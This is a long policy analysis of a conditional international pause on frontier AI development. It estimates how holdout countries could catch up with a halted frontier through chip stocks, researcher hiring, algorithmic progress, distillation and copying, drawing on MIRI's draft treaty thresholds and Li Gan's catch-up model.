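The MIRI draft would bar its members from selling AI chips to countries outside the agreement. This ban is more important during a pause than before one, because if the signers stopped expanding their data centres but their chip companies could still sell to anyone, holdouts could buy the chips the signers would otherwise have bought. Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is more than four times the stock of a holdout with 10% of the world's compute.

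With a ban in force, an importer's stock would shrink as chips wore out, though it is unclear how fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, but that the exact figure is controversial. The table below assumes that a holdout starts with five million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027 and loses between 5% and 20% of its stock each year. The first row, included for comparison, shows growth after any losses. All amounts are in millions.

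| Holdout | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, stock doubles every year | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Ban, makes no chips | 4.0–4.8 | 2.6–4.3 | 1.6–3.9 |
| Ban, makes 1 million a year | 5.0–5.8 | 5.0–7.1 | 5.0–8.4 |
| Ban, China's best case | 5.0–5.8 | 8.0–10.1 | 32–38 |

China's best case assumes one million a year in 2027 and 2028, four million in 2029, and 15 million a year in 2030 and 2031. The 2030 figure is the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, and the 2029 and 2031 figures are guesses chosen to fit with it.

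In a one-year pause, the ban mostly prevents growth, and wear hardly matters. Over three years, the difference between a country that can make chips and one that cannot becomes large. Over five years, that difference could decide whether the pause is safe, because if China met the most optimistic forecasts, it would have well over half as much compute as the whole world has now. A trigger that was safe in 2027 could therefore be unsafe by 2031, even if no country left the agreement. Extending the ban to memory, chipmaking machines and their spare parts would make China much less likely to meet those forecasts.

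Smugglers would still get some chips through. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they brought China an average of roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents a year between late 2022 and 2025. An importer with a stock of five million that lost 10% a year would need 500,000 more each year to stay level, so smuggling at the median rate would slow the decline but not stop it. Smuggling at the top of Epoch AI's range, about 500,000 a year, would be enough to stop it.

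Legal exceptions could do more damage than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It is also unclear how strict the United States will be. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes strict enforcement and a bargain with China as both possible, and something in between as more likely.

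A conditional pause is also weak because countries can see it coming. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units of high-bandwidth memory, enough for one to two million Huawei chips, before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. A country that planned to stay outside the pause would have the same incentive to buy chips while other states were still signing. The ban would work better if it began when states signed rather than when the trigger was reached, or if the signers measured the outside share on the last day before the pause rather than on the day they negotiated it.

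### Where the researchers are

For now, AI projects need skilled researchers as well as chips. Most of those researchers work in China and the United States, which also have most of the chips. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) relays a count by *The Economist* in which the two countries lead in top AI researchers, based on the workplaces of people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The gap between the two countries is much smaller in researchers than in compute. If China stayed outside the pause, the countries outside it could have a large share of the top researchers even if they had only a small share of the chips.

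A competitive project seems to need a few hundred skilled people rather than many thousands. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model lists about 200 authors, and Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models lists more than 500. These counts give only a rough size, because author lists include people who did fairly routine work and leave out others who kept the company running. China clearly has enough skilled people. A smaller country with plenty of money and chips but no frontier laboratory might not, and would have to hire them from abroad.

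A pause would make that easier by leaving thousands of experienced people in the signing countries unable to do the work they know best. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter alone has several times as many signers as DeepSeek's list has authors, and they are only part of the workforce. Most of these workers would presumably stay, because they have families and homes, many believe in slowing down, and the signing countries would need them for safety research. But a holdout might need only 50 or 100 experienced people to lead a larger local staff, and AI researchers are used to changing employers for money. Meta offered researchers enormous pay packages when it was trying to catch up in 2025.

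The people who moved would also take unpublished methods with them. That is a reason for signers to plan for departures early, for instance by paying staff to stay and restricting work for foreign AI projects. Signers could also try to hire a holdout's best researchers. A long pause would make all this harder, because a researcher who might wait six months would be less likely to wait five years.

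### How much extra researchers would help

The AI Futures Project thinks talent matters less than compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, a project with 1,000 times as many researchers, each as productive as the best humans, but no additional compute did research only 25 times faster. It therefore argues that China would gain little from having two to four times as much talent as the United States. It adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

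That is reasonable when the question is whether China would overtake the United States, but the effect is large enough to matter for a pause. If the returns followed the same curve throughout, twice as many researchers would make research about 1.4 times faster, and four times as many would make it about 1.9 times faster. A holdout that would otherwise have needed 24 months would need about 17 in the first case and 13 in the second. The true effect could be smaller, since the additional workers in the model are all exceptionally good, or larger, since the first additions to a small team usually help most.

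AI agents are now doing some of this work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Growth that fast would multiply usage by 4,000 in a year, so it cannot last long. The figure also measures how much researchers use the agents, not how many colleagues the agents replace. But a laboratory with some of the world's best engineers would hardly spend so much on agents that did not help.

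Holdouts can also get agents, because Chinese laboratories have released strong models, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download and run. A pause would not remove the copies already downloaded. These models are probably worse at research than the best American models, which the signers could keep to themselves. Even so, a holdout with 100 good researchers and enough chips might now do what recently took several hundred people.

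This makes a shortage of staff a weaker safeguard than it was a few years ago, and it makes compute more important, since AI agents run on the same chips as experiments. Signers could reasonably assume that a lack of people would at first cause some delay for a holdout without its own laboratory, but it would be risky to assume that the delay would last for the whole pause.

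## What a given stock of chips can train

The simplest way to judge a holdout's chips is to work out the largest training run they could do:

size of run in FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

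### One run

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilization, a reasonable figure for a large run, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, or roughly 10²¹ a month.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A group that size would need about five years to do a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days for the same run, which implies 10¹⁵ operations a second from each chip. An H100 could reach that speed at 50% utilization if it used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles its peak speed. At the slower rate implied by the five-year estimate, 500,000 H100s would complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

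Developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs, so outsiders estimate it from their chips. OpenAI had just under 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three to four months, according to the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. A third of OpenAI's research and training chips could do about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, or nearly 4 × 10²⁷ if its compute has quadrupled since, as Epoch AI expected. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, could do 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time if it did nothing else. So 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is a fair guess for a frontier run today, though it could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

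The table shows what different stocks of chips could do at 40% utilization, with the world's total at 50 million H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Share of world | FLOP in 1 month | FLOP in 3 months | FLOP in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00003% | 1.7 × 10²² | 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 1 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 80,000 | 0.16% | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
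| 500,000 | 1% | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.7 million | 3.4% | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

A single project with 1% of the world's compute could match a frontier run in about six months. At a 95% trigger, a national project with two thirds of the outside compute would need less than two months. At a 99% trigger, it would need only about nine months.

If signers tolerated only holdouts without enough chips for one frontier-sized run, they would have to reject every trigger up to 99%. But a holdout with enough chips may not know how to do the run well. China has had enough for some time, and its models still trail American ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of the compute that AI laboratories buy goes to experiments, and even small Chinese laboratories such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Signers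 therefore can't judge a holdout only by whether it has enough chips for a single run.

Comparing run sizes can also make a holdout look weaker than it is, because a holdout that trains later, with better methods, needs fewer FLOP to match the signers' models than the signers used to train them.

### How better methods stretch the same chips

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g every year, then

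chips needed after t years = chips needed today ÷ gᵗ

The best-known estimate of g is about 3. MIRI takes it from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Estimates for followers are much higher, with 20 as a central estimate.

Suppose a frontier model takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, which a million H100-equivalents could do in three months. This is how many chips a holdout would need to train an equally capable model in the same time:

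| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate (3× a year) | 1 million | 330,000 | 110,000 | 37,000 |
| High rate (20× a year) | 1 million | 50,000 | 2,500 | 125 |

Even at the low rate, a holdout with 1% of today's chips would get as much out of them after three years of a pause as it could get today from 27% of the world's chips.

The three-year figure at the high rate is hard to believe. Researchers measured these rates while the whole industry was looking for better methods and buying more chips every year, and a pause would stop most of that work. A lone holdout seems more likely to gain quickly for a year or so as it adopts methods already in circulation, then slow down. The high rate is a useful cautious assumption for the first year but much less useful for the third.

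### The dispute over how fast followers improve

A follower only has to match a level that someone else has already reached, so its compute needs may fall faster than the industry average. In December 2025, MIRI published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an attempt to measure that rate directly.

The author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released between 2023 and 2025 with the models' scores on a benchmark index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each score, the author picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to show how the compute needed fell over time. On a weighted average of these lines, the compute needed falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. The median is a 16-fold fall. The author also considered earlier research and forecast a 20-fold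 fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two inefficient models were driving the result. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had a reputation for using huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, so later models could easily match them with far less. The author reran the analysis without either model. The average fell from 60× to 44× per year, and the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted that the objection was wrong, but suspected that Grok 3 alone accounted for most of the drop, and trusted the median more.

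The method had other weaknesses. The yearly gain ranged from 1.15 times at one capability level to more than 19,000 times at another, which suggests the method is unstable. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks. Newer models also use more compute to answer a question, which a count of training compute leaves out. Still, when the two compared forecasts, the reader expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold in a year, not far from the author's 20-fold, but thought even 13-fold overstated the underlying progress.

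The objection about inefficient models did not overturn the estimate, but it matters for a pause because how much compute a holdout can save depends partly on how efficiently the signers used theirs. If the best model when the pause begins is good mainly because it is huge, a holdout could match it with a small fraction of the compute.

At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that changes to the core learning method, apart from the switch to today's standard network design, have probably saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. The author admits to having no experience of training language models. The estimate leaves out better data, faster software and the later stages of training, all of which would help a holdout. As a check, the author compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that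 matches it and costs $73 to train. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. The author guesses that cheaper hardware explains a factor of six, which leaves a factor of 100, or about 1.9 times a year.

An experiment gives nearly the same figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of publicly available methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A holdout can download the public datasets, but it would find it harder to get the private data that leading laboratories pay human experts to write.

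Most other estimates are higher. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates about 4.5 times a year, including improvements after pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold. For a signer, three times a year seems a sensible low assumption. Ten to 20 times is a sensible high one for the first year, since even the critic of the 60-fold estimate thought three was too low for followers.

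### Methods that only pay off at large scale

Small developers seem to benefit less from new methods than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that developers at the frontier of compute had become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those training small models had improved much more slowly, at a rate closer to that of hardware. The two changes that helped large runs most were the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and a 2022 correction to how developers split compute between a bigger model and more training data.

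Davidson illustrates the effect with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might make a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the contrast into two formulas. Economists usually assume that capability C is the quality of the methods, A, multiplied by the training compute, T:

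C = A × T

In that case, better methods help everyone in proportion. In the most extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T

and methods help only a developer with enough compute to use them. Suppose A is 100. A developer with T = 10 has a capability of 10 × 10 = 100, and doubling A changes nothing. A developer with T = 1,000 has a capability of 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, and doubling A doubles it.

If this is even partly true, a project with a few hundred chips could not make much use of the signers' best methods, which would make the three-year figure of 125 chips even less plausible. But a holdout with 1% of the world's compute could do runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, large enough to benefit from almost everything the frontier laboratories have learned. The finding is therefore reassuring mostly about projects that would be too small to affect a percentage trigger anyway.

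A ban on chip sales would also slow a larger holdout, because its training runs could not keep growing. Davidson's example suggests that the effect in any one year is modest. A company enlarges its training run from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and gets a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods, so the new methods give a gain of about 3.3 times. Without the larger run, they would have given a gain of 2.5 times. If these yearly gains continued for three years, they would compound to 16-fold without larger runs and 37-fold with them.

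Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could also slow the discovery of new methods, since some methods only show their value in large runs. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cautions that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they knew their runs were about to grow. A holdout with a fixed number of chips would look for methods that work at that scale, and nobody knows how many of those remain to be found.

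### The faster pace of 2026

New data suggest that progress at the frontier has sped up this year. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case a sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the models for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

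The acceleration could be a one-off. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods it had accumulated and then used chips it already had but had lacked a good training run for. gw thinks anyone who claims a lasting acceleration must first rule out this explanation.

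The measurement also has problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the code sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces partway through the series, which may distort the comparison. The loss also barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI had made most of that progress after pretraining, by teaching models to reason. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and likewise points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code.

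Signers can't convert the sevenfold figure into a value for g, because both bigger runs and better methods lower the loss, and because the data cover a leader rather than a follower. Still, both readings count against a trigger based on older rates. If the acceleration lasts, the rates measured before 2026 are too low. If gw is right, a developer that had been short of good large runs jumped ahead within months once it could do them, and a holdout that suddenly got many chips might do the same.

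### Starting from other people's models

A holdout can start with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and use its own compute only to improve it, because the original developer has already done the pretraining. For this reason, Scher and colleagues' treaty would set a lower limit for further training of existing models than for training new ones. Sixteen H100s could reach that lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, in about six months.

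A holdout can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which developers loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation does not take much data. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens (short pieces of text) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

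How much compute distillation saves depends on what the smaller model has to be good at. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and tested them on competition math problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA). At any one time, R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
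| Copy | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled copy of R1 with a fifth of the active parameters kept nearly all of R1's skill at mathematics but scored a third lower in science. Across a broader range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the benchmarks, and developers still have to do their own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well on many kinds of task.

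Holdouts can copy methods as well as models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, including DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, against a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute while the frontier keeps moving, partly because the leader advances during the months a follower needs to train each new model. A pause would remove that reason for doubt, because the leader would stop advancing.

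A halt would end only part of this help.

| Source of help | What continues during the pause | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Use of every copy already downloaded, and new releases by other holdouts | Better models from signers |
| Training on rivals' outputs | Copying the signers' existing models for as long as outsiders can use them | Any rise in the level available to copy |
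| Copying methods | Use of everything already published, leaked or carried abroad by staff | Most new methods, if the signers also restrict research |

Signers could reduce distillation by refusing to sell their best models to customers in holdout countries, though some would still get access through resellers and false accounts.

A frontier run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP takes a million H100-equivalents three months. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, a holdout needs about 250,000. After a year of algorithmic progress at the low rate, which is threefold, it needs about 80,000, roughly the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site and 0.16% of the world's total. Using the high rate would count some of the savings twice, because followers were already distilling other companies' models in the years it covers.

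### How MIRI chose its limits

MIRI's draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². MIRI says it would rather limit what AI can do, but that a developer only learns what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late. Inspectors can, however, work out the size of a run before it starts.

MIRI thinks nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher would take, so it did not derive the numbers from a model of how much compute is dangerous. It considered using scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as training compute grows, but someone would first have to connect a given loss to real abilities. The laws also apply only when methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

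As a precaution, MIRI set its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the frontier, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. A run of that size costs about a million dollars and uses about a fifth of the compute behind OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. MIRI did not consider even the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense. It also expected a delay of one or two years before any treaty took effect. If algorithmic progress made training three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit after two years would match a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. At 20 times a year, it would match a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to a recent frontier run.

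One reason to set a higher limit was that inspectors would notice 100,000 chips far more easily than 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. It set the lower limit at 10²², high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Training runs between the two limits could use only methods that existed before the treaty.

MIRI describes the result as two gambles. The first is that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods known when the treaty begins. The second is that nobody can build one with 10²² FLOP and whatever methods people develop illegally afterwards. Both numbers can be revised, and MIRI says it is not attached to them.

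The limits would bind only treaty members, but members who believed the limits were necessary could hardly tolerate a holdout that exceeded them. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month and 80 reach it in a year. A 99% trigger would leave 500,000 H100-equivalents outside the treaty, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. To keep a holdout from reaching it within a year, the trigger would have to be about 99.9998%, so in practice every country with a data centre would have to join.

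## How fast a holdout reaches a frontier that has stopped

A holdout with enough chips for a frontier training run still has to learn how to build a frontier model, partly through its own research and partly by copying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan treats these as separate sources of progress and works out how long a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

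### Own research and diffusion

The model measures how capable the leader's and the follower's AI is on a single scale. The distance between them is the gap, G, and the follower's speed is

progress per month = a + d × G

Here a is the follower's own research, the progress its staff and compute would make if it had nobody to copy. The other term is diffusion, the progress from copying the leader's work, which closes a fixed fraction d of the remaining gap each month.

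When the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + dG a month. The catch-up time follows in three steps.

1. Since a + dG equals d × (G + a/d), the quantity G + a/d shrinks at the constant rate d. After t months, it has fallen to e^(−dt) times its starting value.
2. The follower catches up when the gap is zero, which happens when this quantity has fallen to a/d.
3. It therefore has to shrink by a factor of (G + a/d) ÷ (a/d), which is 1 + dG/a.

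Writing u for dG/a, with G the gap at the moment of the halt, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ d

The number u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the time the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower was getting four times as much progress from copying as from its own work.

A follower that was keeping pace with the leader was moving at a + dG, so its lag was G ÷ (a + dG) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

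T ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

This ratio is 1 when there is no diffusion and grows as diffusion becomes more important. A halted leader stays ahead for longer than the lag suggests because the lag reflects how fast the follower moves while the leader keeps producing new things to copy. Once the leader stops, the follower copies what is left, slows down, and has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research.

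### How six months becomes twelve

In Gan's main case, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. That ratio of 2 requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplied about 80% of the follower's progress before the halt. The table shows this case over the year, with the gap given in months of the leader's progress before the halt. A speed of 1 is the leader's speed before it stopped.

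| Months since the halt | Gap left | Follower's speed | Progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. Signers who assumed the pace of the first six months would continue would expect it to catch up about three months earlier than it does.

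These figures assume that *a* stays constant. Gan also has a fuller version, in which the follower's compute doubles every six months and better AI makes research more productive. Gan sets the research elasticity, which is how strongly research speed responds to compute, at one half, so quadrupling compute doubles research speed. The follower's compute quadruples every year, so its research speed doubles every year, before counting any gains from better AI. With the same lag and catch-up time, diffusion in this version closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

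### Where the inputs come from

The lag and the catch-up time are both judgments by the AI Futures Project in *How to pace the US frontier*. The project expects catching up to take longer than the lag because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. The paper includes no calculation for the catch-up time, and the whole set of proposals took less than a week to put together.

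| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 6 months | AI Futures Project's judgment (4 to 8 months) |
| Catch-up time | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Compute growth | doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Research elasticity | one half | Gan's assumption |
| Diffusion, d | 10.6% of the gap a month | fitted to the lag and catch-up time |
| Follower's own research | 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability | fitted to the lag and catch-up time |
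| Diffusion's share at the start | 81% | follows from the fit |

Because the 12 months was an input to the model, nobody can cite the model as evidence for that number. Gan points out that nobody has measured the 81% either. The model can show what else must be true if the two judgments are right, and how the catch-up time would change if something else changed.

The fit is also sensitive to the lag. If the catch-up time is 12 months, diffusion has to account for 94% of the follower's progress with a lag of four months instead of six, but only 58% with a lag of eight months. The AI Futures Project considers lags of four to eight months plausible, so the follower's own research could account for between 6% and 42% of its progress.

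Gan's fitted follower may do too little research of its own. At an elasticity of one half, its speed matches that of a project with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That share might fit a small Chinese company, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It seems low for a national project in a country with roughly a tenth of America's compute. A follower with more compute would catch up in less than 12 months.

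### Which results apply to an open holdout

Most of *Agreements Have a Clock* deals with a different problem, in which two countries have agreed to pause and either might secretly carry on. Each weighs what it could gain by cheating against the chance that inspectors find out in time. The agreement holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each side less than the agreement is worth to it. In the main example, this condition fails after 18.9 months.

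A holdout has not signed the agreement and has no reason to hide its work, so more inspections would not deter it. The 18.9-month figure also depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. It is no guide to how long a conditional pause can last while someone openly develops AI outside it.

The results for a leader that halts alone while the follower continues apply here, with the signers together as the leader and the most advanced holdout as the follower. If the holdout needs 12 months to catch up and the signers need four months to respond, the pause could last eight months before the signers would have to act.

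### What slows the follower down

Signers can try to lengthen the catch-up time by restricting chips or protecting their methods and AI models. Gan calculates three such changes with the fuller version of the model. The last three rows of the table come from solving the same equation for complete cuts.

| Change | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
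| Follower's own research speed cut by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months |
| No growth in research capacity | about 15 months |
| No diffusion | about 20 months |
| Neither growth nor diffusion | about 39 months |

Each of the partial measures gains less than three months. Cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter would be hard, since at an elasticity of one half it means removing about 44% of its compute. Diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, but halving it helps less than that share suggests, because slower copying keeps the gap wide for longer and so leaves more to copy in later months.

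For small changes, cutting a holdout's own research by 1% adds 1% of the lag to the catch-up time, and cutting diffusion by 1% adds 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. In the main case, the lag and the difference are both six months, so a 10% cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. If the lag were four months and the catch-up time still 12, a cut in diffusion would add twice as much time as an equal cut in research. If the lag were eight months, it would add half as much. Signers who don't know how much a holdout relies on copying can't tell which measure would help more, which is a reason to use both.

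Completely stopping growth alone gains about three months, and completely stopping diffusion alone gains about eight. Doing both gains 27, because the follower can no longer make up for weak research by copying, or for lost copying by adding chips. No government could stop both completely, since holdouts already have published methods and downloaded models. So 39 months is closer to an upper limit than a forecast for this follower, and it is still well short of a five-year pause.

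The ceiling could be too high because the model treats diffusion as steady, while a spy who stole the signers' best AI model would close the gap in a day. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. It suggests that a country might end up with a longer lead by pausing development and putting its effort into security than by continuing to race.

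### Slowing down instead of stopping

Gan also models a leader that keeps moving slowly, at speed v. The gap then settles at (v − a) ÷ d, and the follower never overtakes as long as v is at least a. A follower level with the leader has nothing to copy, so the leader only has to match the speed of the follower's own research.

In the model, the leader could stay ahead by spending just 0.86% of its compute on making AI more capable, compared with the half it normally spends. If it spent only 0.5%, the follower would pass it after about 20 months. In theory, signers could stop nearly all their development and keep a small joint project going to stay ahead. But their lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving them hardly any time to react if the holdout turned out to be faster than they thought. The project would also keep advancing the frontier, which would defeat the purpose of the pause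 if the next level of capability is the dangerous one.

### A project that starts late

A holdout might start a serious project only after the pause has begun, either because it spends a year buying chips first or because it signed the agreement and later left. Gan calculates the catch-up time for a follower that starts later, assuming the gap is unchanged and the follower's compute is still growing.

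| Start of the project | Catch-up time | Month of the pause in which it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 12 months | 12.0 |
| After 1 year | 8.61 months | 20.6 |
| After 2 years | 5.74 months | 29.7 |

Copying is no faster than before, but the follower's own research is about twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. These numbers hardly change if AI takes twice as long to get from automating programming to outdoing human scientists in every field.

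Waiting to start shortens the warning that signers get, though it doesn't get the holdout to the frontier any sooner. If signers need 12 months to notice, withdraw and restart their own development, they would be just in time against a project that began on the first day of the pause, over three months late against one that began after a year, and over six months late against one that began after two. A response time that was adequate when the pause began can therefore become inadequate even if no holdout has done any visible AI development.

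How much the time a holdout needs declines depends on its chip supply. Gan assumes compute grows fourfold a year, while the world's AI capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. A holdout that could not buy or make more chips would still need about 15 months no matter when it started, minus any time saved by better methods.

### Passing the frontier and still losing

A follower that overtakes a halted leader can still lose the race. In one of Gan's cases, the leader halts for 36 months while the follower keeps working and passes the halted frontier in month 12. The leader restarts in month 36, and in month 39.6 it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

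This happens because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. Meanwhile the leader's compute has doubled six times. When the leader restarts, its research runs about eight times as fast as when it stopped, and it covers in 3.6 months what would have taken 18.

The result depends on signers adding chips throughout the pause, which an agreement might well forbid. If the leader restarted with only the compute it had on the first day, while the follower's compute had kept doubling, then under the same equations the follower would finish in about month 48 and the leader in month 54.

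Even in the favourable case, the holdout is ahead for about two years, which breaks a frontier requirement. Whether it also breaks a lead requirement depends on what the holdout can do with its lead. Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that matching a rival's best model matters less than total compute, because compute limits how many copies of a model a country can run. Under a capability requirement, however, it makes no difference who finishes first, because the holdout could cause a catastrophe before the signers restart.

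### The gap between Chinese and American AI

The best available check on these numbers is how far Chinese models have trailed American ones. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months comes from its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day since early 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds how long it has been since the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

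Estimates from 2026 range much more widely. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. DeepSeek's paper said three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* measured Kimi K3 on two indexes and got very different results.

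| Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | the same model | 3–6 months |
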